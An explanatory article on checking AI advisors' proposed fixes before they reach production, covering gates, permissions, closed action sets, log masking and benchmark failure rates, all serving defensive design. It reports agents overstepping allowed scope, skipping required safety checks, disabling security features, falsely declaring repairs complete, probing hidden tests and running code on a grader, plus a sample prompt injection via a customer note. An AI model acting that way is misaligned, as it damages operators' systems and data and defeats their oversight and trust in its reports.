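# Trust boundaries between AI advisors and live systems: checking model-written code and repairs before they run

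## From a model's suggestion to a change in a live system

When a website or a company's internal software fails, engineers look for the cause and then make a change meant to end the fault or limit its effects. Such a change is a *remediation*, and the live system that real users depend on is *production*. An *AI advisor* is a language-model system that diagnoses the fault and proposes a remediation, whether or not it can also carry it out. Its *proposal* may be a named action ("restart this service"), a command, a script, a patch to program code or an altered configuration file.

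The large cloud providers sell such systems. Microsoft offers the Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running), and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the AWS DevOps Agent. According to AWS, its agent starts investigating as soon as an alert or support ticket comes in, then produces a plan with steps to resolve the incident, confirm that the fix worked, and revert the change if necessary.

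A model's suggestion has no effect on a live system until it is executed. Between suggestion and execution, it crosses a *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between components that deserve different degrees of trust. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents for running networks and IT systems, puts this boundary at the interface where a proposal becomes an executed action.

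### A checkout service runs out of memory

Suppose an online shop has a checkout service that accepts a customer's basket and payment and records the order. One evening an engineer changes the service's configuration to enlarge its cache, a store of recently used data that saves the service from repeating database queries. During the night the cache grows towards the new limit, the service runs out of memory and crashes, and customers get an error page when they try to pay. The AI advisor reads the alert and suggests three repairs: roll the configuration back to the previous version, restart the service, or run a script the model has just written to delete old cache files.

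### The path of a proposal

The advisor starts from *telemetry*, the logs, metrics and traces that engineers use to monitor a system. (A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it.) In this case, the advisor has a memory graph, crash messages and a jump in failed payments, along with the record of the evening's configuration change and perhaps a runbook, a set of written instructions for known faults. Some of these inputs deserve more trust than others. Bilal and colleagues treat signed configuration records and formal policies as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat messages and log text that users can influence as untrusted. A checkout log may well be untrusted, since it can repeat whatever a customer typed into the delivery-notes field. Under their rule, untrusted material can suggest a hypothesis but must not drive a change without an independent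 check.

The model then concludes that memory ran out because the configuration change made the cache grow. This diagnosis is plausible, but it is still only text generated from those inputs. Bilal and colleagues warn that explanations can be coherent yet only loosely grounded in the system under investigation. Any doubt about the diagnosis also applies to the proposed repair, and the repair script may be badly written even if the diagnosis is correct. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) clearly separates trusted from untrusted components for agents that manage Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Podala Narasimha trusts Kubernetes's own control components, the policy engines, the identity provider and the gateway through which the agent's requests pass, but not the model, the agent process, anything it has read or any code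 it has generated.

The proposal now goes to one or more *gates*, which are checks that the model cannot alter. Each gate lets a proposal pass, stops it or sends it to a person. Bilal and colleagues write the simplest kind as a function, *g(a, E, Π, I)*, whose value is 1 (allow) or 0 (deny). Here *a* is the proposed action; *E* is the evidence trace, which lists every query the advisor ran and the answer it received; *Π* is the organisation's policy; and *I* is a set of invariants, conditions that must hold at all times, such as "at least two copies of checkout are running". The gate is on the trusted side of the boundary, but only for the things it checks. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound gate guarantees nothing about conditions left out of it, stale evidence or defects in the checker.

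A separate component should hold the credentials and execute changes, so that the model never has the credentials. Podala Narasimha describes an incident much like the shop's, a rise in errors in a checkout service. One agent with read-only access summarises the logs for another, which proposes a restart. The gateway's policy requires approval for restarts in production, so the gateway suspends the call. An on-call engineer approves that exact call, a tool server submits it, and Kubernetes checks the request against its own rules, which provides a second check if the gateway's policy is wrong. This is a proposed design, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements for it.

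The last step is verification, and the advisor's statement that the incident is over deserves no more trust than its diagnosis did. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, memory use on a service has climbed for two hours to 94%. The agent finds no recent deployment, recalls that a restart helped last time, and proposes another. After the restart, memory use is 42% and the agent marks the incident as resolved. But a restart empties a program's memory whatever filled it, so a low reading just afterwards is weak evidence that the fault has gone. In the shop, a restart would leave the enlarged cache setting in place.

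None of the evaluations that Bilal and colleagues found follows a change all the way through proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. Their search, which ran to 28 August 2026, found 13 operational systems with some form of evaluation: one read-only assistant, seven that diagnose faults using tools, and five that propose changes or make them within limits.

### Advising, acting after approval and acting automatically

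AI advisors work in three modes. In *advice only*, the system reads telemetry and writes text, and a person makes the change by hand. In *action after approval*, the system can make the change itself, but only after a person consents. In *automatic action*, it makes the change without a person's approval, subject to any gates in place.

The largest step is from an agent that only advises to one that acts once a person approves, although a person still decides in both cases. Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute, and say that checks, rollback and audit become mandatory once the agent has even one tool that executes. An agent that waits for approval already has such a tool, so if the approval mechanism fails, there may be nothing else to stop its changes from reaching production.

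AWS has taken the step from suggestion to change with its DevOps Agent. In documentation from December 2025, AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. In June 2026, it released *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes a person has approved.

Microsoft's agent has all three modes, called ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. In Microsoft's sample request for Review mode, the agent proposes restarting a service that is short of memory, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. Review is the general default, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless the customer changes it. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It decides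 for itself whether to send emails, post to chat or query outside data sources. The mode determines only whether the agent must ask. The customer sets its permissions separately, and these determine what it can reach.

In an account of a year of running the agent, Microsoft's engineers argue that if every meaningful step needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. They want to make more kinds of actions safe enough to run unattended. For now, they write, the agent can read freely, but every change waits for a person's approval and deletions fail outright. This boundary is stricter than the Autonomous mode in the customer documentation.

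### When advice alone does the damage

A model that can only give advice can still cause harm to a live system, even though it cannot change the system directly. When an engineer pastes a generated command into a terminal, it runs with the engineer's own rights, which are often broader than any that a company would give to a machine. Nothing checks the command before it runs unless the target system does.

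Two cases from March 2026 show how this happens. In the first, reported by The Information, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice. Large amounts of company data were then accessible to unauthorised engineers for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case under 18 March as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026); "Sev 1" is Meta's second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled. The agent's only unapproved action was posting text, so an approval step that covers only infrastructure changes, like the one in Microsoft's Review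 mode, would not have stopped it.

The other case is in dispute. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed a Financial Times account that linked four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week to the company's own AI initiatives. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon has an interest in that wording, but the two explanations are compatible. Outdated documentation led to bad advice, an engineer acted on it, and Amazon's systems didn't limit the effect. Other cases, such as the deletion at the software company PocketOS and the outage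 of AWS Cost Explorer, a cost-reporting tool, involved agents with their own access.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and the limits of a prompt

Nobody meant harm at Meta or Amazon. In *prompt injection*, by contrast, an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A customer of the shop could enter a delivery note telling any system that reads it to free space by clearing the shop's whole data directory. The checkout service writes the note to its log, and the advisor reads the log. The cleanup script might then contain a command to delete the data directory instead of the cache folder inside it. The model could have produced the same command by misreading the directory layout. Either way, the operating system runs it under the same credential and deletes the same files. In the words of Microsoft's engineers, at the point of execution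 "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command." A gate that examines the action and its target can therefore catch both, whereas a filter that searches the logs for hostile wording can at best catch the attack.

Better wording in the prompt does not remove the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can fix that flaw because databases offer a way to pass in text that will never be run as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, including both instructions and log lines. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a go-between with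 privileges that someone without them can exploit. David C acknowledges that techniques for marking outside text as data make attacks harder, but says the dependable safeguards are deterministic ones outside the model that limit what the system can do.

An instruction such as "never delete anything outside the cache folder" is one more piece of text among the rest, so it makes the deletion less likely but not impossible, even without an attacker. In one incident at Microsoft, an agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting down a rented, software-defined computer and releasing the hardware beneath it. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. A program outside the model that enforced the limit would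 have counted the completed checks and blocked the deallocation because only three were done.

### What could go wrong with each repair

Engineers use three ideas to compare such risks. *Least privilege* means that a component gets only the rights its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. According to the AWS guide quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, AWS applies this idea to its agent by treating the permissions a customer grants as the maximum and limiting each session to the one operation an operator has approved. *Blast radius* is how much of a system an action could harm if it goes wrong. *Reversibility* is how fully and quickly someone can undo the action's effects.

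Rolling back the configuration addresses the likely cause, and the newer version stays on file, so an engineer can restore it within minutes. But rolling back the whole file can do harm by also reversing any other settings that colleagues changed the same evening, such as a payment provider's address. Shrinking the cache also sends more queries to the database. If the engineer enlarged the cache because the database was overloaded, the rollback moves the failure to the database. Bilal and colleagues note that stored configurations drift away from what is running, so the "previous version" may never have been live in that form.

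A restart is quick and familiar, but it cuts off payments in progress. If the provider has charged a customer's card but the service has not yet recorded the order, the customer has paid without getting an order, and another restart does not fix that. The service also comes back with an empty cache, so the database takes the full load at once. Since the enlarged limit remains, memory refills and the same alert fires, which may prompt the advisor to restart the service again. Podala Narasimha describes a similar loop, in which an agent worsens an incident by repeatedly restarting a program whose failures originate in a database. Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. No incident counts support this judgement, but the mechanism is plausible.

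The script is the worst of the three on both blast radius and reversibility. It may treat files as "old" because nobody has modified them for a week, even though the service still reads them every minute. A wrong path or an empty folder-name variable can make it delete files from a parent directory that also holds receipts or customer uploads, which can't be recovered without a backup. The script may not even help, because deleting files from a disk usually frees disk space but not the program's memory. A ban on deletion commands might not stop it. Microsoft blocks its agent from running Azure's delete and remove commands, but a script can erase files inside a machine without using them. Microsoft's engineers also report a gap, since closed, in which an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another. If the script's credential covered only the cache folder, the same wrong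 path would produce an error message and leave the receipts intact.

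## How often model-written repairs fail or cause damage

How strict the shop's gates need to be depends on how often an AI advisor's repairs go wrong. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks in which they deliberately break a test system, let an agent try to repair it and check the result. A repair can fail in four ways, and each calls for a different defence. The advisor may name the wrong cause, or name the right cause but choose the wrong repair. The repair may work only until the next restart, or it may bring checkout back but break something else. In most of these tests the agent made its changes without anyone's approval, so the results show roughly what would reach production without a gate.

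### Wrong diagnoses

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 repair problems on live Kubernetes systems that run test applications, such as a hotel-booking site and a social network. The agent can query telemetry and run Kubernetes commands. The faults range from a wrong port number in a configuration file to disk reads that sometimes fail, and some problems combine several faults. Runs can also include *noise*, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a few dropped network packets. In noisy runs, two randomly chosen disturbances start every five minutes and last two minutes each, so the agent has to work out which symptoms belong to the failure it is supposed to fix.

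Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for incident response, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against the known cause using a nine-question checklist. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95. After the agent reports that its repair is finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

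Between 38.1% and 72.6% of diagnoses were correct, depending on the pairing and the noise. Noise lowered accuracy for every pairing, by 2 to 11 percentage points, because the agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly for the cause. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was pursuing. Accuracy was lower, between 15.4% and 51.3%, on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. When disk reads failed intermittently, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed examining the disk. A designer using models of this generation in a busy system should assume that four to six diagnoses in ten are wrong.

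Accuracy can be much higher when the list of possible causes is short. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. The correct answer was always one of six services and one of eight fault types. Models that also received retrieved reference material named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. These scores are a poor guide to how well an advisor will diagnose a fault that nobody has listed in advance.

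A repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. In Clark and colleagues' pairings, 40.4% to 78.5% of repairs succeeded. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, in a quiet system, but noise cut it to 61.1%, while Claude Code with the same model stayed near 76%. Repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Some succeeded after a wrong diagnosis because the agent applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others because it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, Stratus, which can undo a failed attempt and retry, averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts are harmless in a test system, but in production each one is another change that customers may notice.

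### The right cause and the wrong repair

In SREGym, between 11% and 32% of repairs failed even though the agent had diagnosed the fault correctly. Qi and colleagues report that models with retrieval chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly, and models without it did so in 59.1% to 75.3%.

Much of the gap comes from what counts as invalid. For each incident, Qi and colleagues define a set of valid plans, each consisting of an operation, a target and any details the operation needs, such as the new memory limit. A plan that leaves out a required detail is invalid, even if it would do no harm. In one incident, a fault in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, stops the shop's cart service from looking up other services. The valid plan repairs the lookup, and restarting a service would not fix it. All five retrieval-aided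 models scored zero on every DNS fault. Qwen was the only model whose plans Qi and colleagues examined live, and its plans often omitted the dependency that needed repair. DNS faults account for 96 of the 302 incidents. On the other 206, Qwen produced a valid plan 71% of the time.

Across the five models, 68% of the invalid plans chose the wrong operation, and 30% chose a plausible operation but were incomplete or malformed. Hardly any targeted the wrong service. The models did well when the right response was routine, such as restarting a crashed program or adding copies of an overloaded service. The shop's fault belongs to a harder group, memory shortages, for which the models almost always found the right service but only 29% to 65% of their plans were valid.

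Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed table that assigns one standard action to each fault type. Given the correct diagnosis, the table produced a valid plan in 59.9% of incidents, compared with 60.5% for the best retrieval-aided model after a correct diagnosis. Letting the model choose the action added very little, although the software did fill in the required details for the table from a list of allowed targets.

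The 62% figure probably overstates how often a repair would fail in practice. When Qi and colleagues ran Qwen's plans on a live cluster, all 146 valid plans restored service, but they counted every invalid plan as a failure, so it is unknown how many of those would also have worked. They also created their faults with Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool. Clark and colleagues object that such tools produce symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only real cure is to switch the tool off. It is reasonable to assume that, after a correct diagnosis, between one in ten and one in three free-form repairs will fail. A gate that accepts only fully detailed plans may reject half or more of the plans it receives.

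### Repairs that restore service and still fail

Checking that the service is back is a weak test of a repair, so *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) examines the state in which the agent leaves the system. Its 20 tasks use a chat system modelled on Slack, a business-management program and an online shop. The agent has narrow permissions and one hour, and must declare when it has finished. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task three times at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 trials in all.

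After the agent stops, a trial must pass two gates to succeed. The *outcome gate* keeps traffic flowing for three minutes and compares successful requests, response times and errors with limits taken from the healthy system. The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent stayed within the permitted scope and left protected data and safeguards intact.

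The best configuration succeeded in 64.3% of trials according to the abstract, 65% according to the conclusion, and 60.0% according to a results chart. Each configuration had only 60 trials, so a difference of five percentage points is three trials. Across all models and settings, 38% of trials succeeded.

| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 trials | 990 trials |
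| Outcome gate failed | 246 trials | 625 trials |

The agents restored service in 2,129 trials, but nearly half of those repairs (990) failed the safety gate. An engineer who looked only at the service's graphs would have accepted these failed repairs too.

The number of unsafe failures depends on how "unsafe" is defined. The safety gate failed 1,615 trials, but these include repairs that lapsed after a restart and trials with missing evidence, as well as repairs that damaged data. A more useful measure of harm is the 448 trials (15%) in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to touch. The detailed failure counts overlap because one trial can fail for several reasons. They are also based on a total of 1,948 failures, while the gate results add up to 1,861, so small differences between the counts mean little.

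Repairs that did not last were more common. In 782 trials (about 26%), the change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. In the shop, this would happen if the agent lowered the cache limit in the running service but not in the stored configuration, because the next restart would bring the old limit back. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 12 tasks with 18 combinations of agent and model, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked and 80.9% of those on whether it lasted. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, such as closing the incident record, but those checks came from just two tasks. A designer should expect roughly a fifth to a quarter of repairs not to last.

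Agents also often misjudge when they have finished. In 1,638 of Fu and colleagues' trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 672 failed. About half of these failed only because the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, for instance because a backlog was still draining. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things after it had applied the correct fix. Agents that made no further change passed 70% of the time, against 53% for those that did. This comparison doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the failures, but it is a reason to send every further change through the gate, even after a fix has been approved.

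An agent's report of success is weak evidence that a repair worked. On the tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials and declared the work complete in 549 of them. Fu and colleagues also built a version of one task in which a hidden process restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent checked its repair with a single test write, which happened to succeed before the fault returned, and reported the fault as resolved.

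Giving the models more time to reason helped only a little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per trial more than doubled.

### Damage elsewhere

The 448 trials with unpermitted changes give some idea of how often a repair goes beyond its task. Fu and colleagues have usable records for 439 of them. The agent changed a different subsystem from the one with the fault in 261 trials, altered protected database settings in 51, and changed the right setting but exceeded its allowed limit in 57. Not every unpermitted change does damage.

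Rates differ widely by model. An unpermitted change was the main recorded reason for failure in about 4% of trials with GPT-6 Astra, 11% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% with Claude Opus 5 (calculated from the failure shares published by Fu and colleagues). The average of 15% is a sensible starting assumption for a model not yet tested on the company's own system.

Vague instructions make overreach more likely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a release, with each request written in 32 versions. The test system and the correct action stay the same across versions, but the wording varies in how clearly it states the action, how exactly it names the target and whether it describes the system as contained or shared. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and ran with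 confirmation switched off. In the study, an agent oversteps when it changes the wrong object or does more than the task requires.

The detailed results show that the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which it asked a question or stopped. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of runs without saying that it covers only those in which the agent acted, and Fu and colleagues repeat it in that form. The lower range estimates how often a vague request will end in an overstep.

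Most of the risk comes from an unclear target. The agents' actions were safe 67.9% of the time when the request named the exact object, but only 8.6% of the time when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained systems (65.5%), so a designer cannot count on the advisor to hold back because an action is dangerous. Agents also exceeded their scope more often when they worked on deployments and traffic routing (59.8% of runs) than on source code, builds or releases (at most 37.6%).

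Human engineers also make mistakes, so models' failure rates should be compared with theirs. DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, has 106 tasks on PostgreSQL databases. According to Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Fu and colleagues don't name that system or its model, so the gap may not hold for current systems. *DiagDBench* (2026), which has 454 expert-annotated test cases on two database systems, also reports persistent limits in the agents it evaluated, so database repair deserves extra caution.

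Some damage happens during diagnosis, so even a step that looks like inspection may need a check before it runs. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the agent must recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes that the database has not yet merged into its main file. Opening the database before copying the log can make the software discard the data the agent needs. This happened in at least one attempt with 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model.

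Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the commands that agents ran with full administrator rights, and it flagged 27 of 16,511. Three of these were destructive file operations, including the deletion of live database copies, and two switched off a security feature across a seven-machine system to get past one faulty rule. These counts are a minimum, because the logs were incomplete and an unflagged command was not necessarily reviewed. Even a low rate per command matters, because a single deletion can destroy the shop's receipts.

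The other 22 flagged commands probed the evaluation itself, mostly by looking for the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 went further in an early version of Incident-Arena, where it ran its own code on the grading machine through a flaw in the test environment. The program that checks a repair therefore has to be as isolated from the agent as the gate that decides whether to let the repair through.

### Why these rates do not transfer directly to another system

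The biggest reason failure rates vary is the mix of incidents. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Qwen's plans were valid for every crashed program but for only 32% of memory shortages. Suppose one company's incidents are 80% crashes and 20% memory shortages, and another's are the reverse. The same model would produce valid plans for about 86% of incidents at the first company and about 46% at the second.

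A model with a better average is not necessarily better at a given fault. On one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, in which new records and background jobs fail, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 15 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. On another, in which messages slow down and then storage does, Astra never succeeded and Opus 5.5 succeeded 87% of the time. Their overall success rates are close, at 59.0% and 54.0%. With only 20 tasks, the uncertainty range around Astra's rate runs from 43% to 74%. A company that picked its advisor from the overall ranking could easily get the weaker model for its most common fault.

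The tasks are not a random sample of incidents either. Fu and colleagues designed theirs to expose weaknesses in leading models, which probably makes failure look more common than it would be in everyday work. In other respects the tests are easier than production. The test applications are smaller than many real systems, and every task has a solution that its designers know. Every trial in SREGym, Incident-Arena and Qi and colleagues' R2Act also begins with a real fault. In production, some alerts are false alarms, and the right response is to change nothing. These benchmarks don't measure how often an advisor would try to repair a healthy system.

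Permissions and supervision differ between companies. Ji and colleagues warn that their rates are for agents acting alone, without the human checks and background knowledge of a real operations team.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 35.7% of Fu and colleagues' trials, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 54.0%. Clark and colleagues and Ji and colleagues tested models older than either, so current models may well do better on the same problems. But a new version can also fail differently. GPT-6 Sol succeeded only slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (39.3% compared with 37.3%), but the share of failures in which the agent never declared itself finished rose from 6% to 27%. A company that changes models therefore needs new measurements, even if the new model has a higher overall score.

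## Restricting what the model can read and request

A wrong or manipulated proposal does less harm if the model never reads the misleading text or cannot request the harmful operation. A company can arrange both, but it first needs a list of everything the model reads and everything its output can change.

### Listing inputs and effects

The list should cover whatever the *harness*, the software around the model, puts into the prompt. Besides telemetry, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include rule files, tool descriptions, recalled memories and summaries of earlier steps. For each channel, an engineer notes who can write to it, because the least trusted writer determines how far to trust the text. The shop's list might look like this:

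| Channel into the model | Who can write to it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics, such as memory use | Monitoring software; customers indirectly, through their traffic | Compare with other telemetry |
| Log and trace text | The checkout program; customers, through delivery notes and other fields | Mask what customers wrote |
| Tickets and chat | Staff; anyone who can contact support | Use as a lead, then confirm |
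| Runbooks and wiki pages | Any employee with editing rights | Check owner and date |
| Code and configuration history | Engineers; suppliers of outside code | Rely only on reviewed versions |
| The advisor's memory | The advisor, from anything it has read | Keep each entry's source with it |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier; whoever wrote what the tool fetched | Fix the tool's version; trust results no more than their source |

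If one row includes writers who deserve different treatment, the engineer should split the row. For example, a ticket from the on-call engineer is better evidence than one a stranger opened through a web form. Bilal and colleagues warn that even internal runbooks and reports on past incidents can be out of date or tampered with.

Memory needs particular care because it can make a stranger's text look like the advisor's own experience. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions and later recalled them on other websites. They also cite tests in which agents merged old memories to save space. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. The harness has to attach these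 labels itself, because text in a log can be falsely attributed to the security team.

On the output side, *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can reach agents, lists the common tools: web browsing, code and shell execution, files and databases, messages to other agents, and outside services such as mail, payments and cloud platforms. For each tool, the engineer writes down what it can change, including effects that do not look like repairs. These include posting an answer on a forum, as the Meta incident showed, saving a memory that a later session will read, and running a query heavy enough to slow the database.

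The engineer can now look for paths that lead from a channel outsiders can write to, through the model, to an effect that matters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) requires that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. An operations advisor has to read logs, so the company must remove the untrusted parts from them, restrict the actions the advisor can trigger, or do both.

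The list also shows which written rules no code enforces. In a study of agents' rule files that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Such rules can also be lost in a long session, when the harness summarizes earlier steps to save space. In one set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. Every "never" rule in the shop's file should have an entry in the list naming the code that enforces it.

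### Masking text that outsiders can write

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that planted telemetry has steered operations agents into harmful repairs. Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes text written by outsiders before the model reads it. This is feasible because telemetry is far more regular than web pages or email. Most log lines consist of a fixed template with a few values filled in. Splitting lines into these parts is the most studied task in preparing logs, according to a survey of language models in IT operations by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025).

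During setup, before the advisor goes live, a program sends a unique marker string through the forms, addresses and headers that the application accepts, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any telemetry entry where the marker appears. A language model drafts a matching rule for each of these entries, and an engineer should check the rules because they may not cover every case.

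During an incident, software applies the rules and replaces each value that came from an outsider with a neutral label. The shop's advisor would read "order failed, delivery note: NOTE-12" instead of the note's text. The same note always gets the same label, so the advisor can still see that one note appears in 400 failed orders. Engineers can still read the original log.

Pasquini and colleagues repeated attacks on three test applications with masking in place, and none succeeded. They also ran 12 operations tasks three times each without an attack. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with masking and 18 without it, so any loss of usefulness is probably small, although 36 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one. Masking is a problem when a customer's text itself causes a fault. If an unusual character in a delivery note crashes the checkout service, someone has to read the note. Masking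 also doesn't protect against a doctored runbook, a malicious tool or a field that the setup missed.

Some free text, such as customers' complaints about failed payments, is too useful to mask. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe using a second, "quarantined" model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Software accepts only a constrained answer from it, such as one of five complaint categories. A hostile complaint could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category, but none of the complaint's text would reach the advisor.

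Comparing different kinds of telemetry gives further protection, because someone who can plant a log line usually cannot also alter the memory graph. Bilal and colleagues propose summarising the metrics, traces and logs as *φ<sub>m</sub>*, *φ<sub>t</sub>* and *φ<sub>ℓ</sub>*, then measuring how much they disagree, *d(φ<sub>m</sub>, φ<sub>t</sub>, φ<sub>ℓ</sub>)*. The evidence counts as consistent if *d* is at most *δ*, a threshold engineers set using clean data. If the shop's log contained a database corruption error while its metrics and traces looked normal, the system would ask for confirmation or give the advisor less freedom to act. Evidence that passes this check can still be false, since several signals can be wrong together.

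### A closed action set

Clean inputs do not prevent the model's own mistakes, so limits on what it can request matter more. A *closed action set* is a fixed list of operations, each with typed and validated arguments. The model chooses from the list and fills in the arguments, but never writes a command. Suppose the shop's advisor wants to undo the evening's change to the cache. Its request goes through four steps:

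1. **The model names an intent.** It asks for "restore setting", with the service "checkout", the setting "cache limit" and the version "previous".
2. **Software validates the arguments.** The service must exist, the setting must be one that the advisor may restore, and the configuration history must contain an earlier version.
3. **Trusted code renders the command.** It looks up the old cache limit and inserts it into a template that an engineer wrote. The model supplies neither the number nor any of the command's text.
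4. **A scanner checks the finished command before dispatch.** The command may use only approved programs and must not contain characters that would start a second command. This step catches mistakes in the template or the validator.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) formally defines such a list as a tuple *F = (A, T, P, σ)*, where *A* is the finite set of action types, *T* defines the types of their parameters, *P* is a set of policy conditions, and *σ* is a function that returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, its parameters and the current context. If *σ* is deterministic, contains no language model and examines every action, then no output from the model can lead to an action that is outside *A* or that *σ* denies. This guarantee covers only authorisation, so the model can still pick an allowed action that makes the incident worse.

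Action definitions need protection too. *Pollard* (2026), a control system for agents, registers each action with a version, an argument schema and a declaration of its side effects. It rejects any request that does not match the registered version. If someone changes "restart" from restarting one copy of a service to restarting them all, a request made under the old definition fails instead of restarting every copy.

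For the shop, a closed set would make each of the advisor's three repairs safer. "Restore setting" changes only the cache limit, whereas rolling back the whole file might also change the payment provider's address. "Restart" can use a template that restarts one copy at a time and waits for payments in progress, so the model cannot omit the wait. No action on the list matches the cleanup script. The nearest, "clear cache", takes a service name but no path. Trusted code reads the path from the configuration, so the model cannot point the deletion at the receipts. A bug in the template could still delete them, but engineers write and test the template once, whereas the model writes a new script each time.

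A schema also deals with the incomplete or malformed plans that Qi and colleagues often saw. Software can reject such a request and report the missing argument to the model before anything changes.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* that restricting a model to five typed actions cut damage to previously healthy services from 25.6% to 14.2%. The remaining damage came from permitted actions. A model can also cause harm by repeating a permitted action, as in the restart loop that Podala Narasimha describes, so each action needs a limit on how often it may run against the same target.

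### A closed set in a security system

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies a closed action set to alerts about break-ins rather than crashes. A central manager collects events from many machines and groups them into incidents. A language model analyses each incident and can request only six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script from the manager's templates.

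The manager checks each command in three ways before sending it. The action must be on the list, each argument must match a required pattern, and the finished command must pass a scan for unapproved programs and special shell characters. A small program on the target machine then runs the command. Waiting periods for each target and a cap on actions per cycle prevent a burst of alerts from causing many changes at once.

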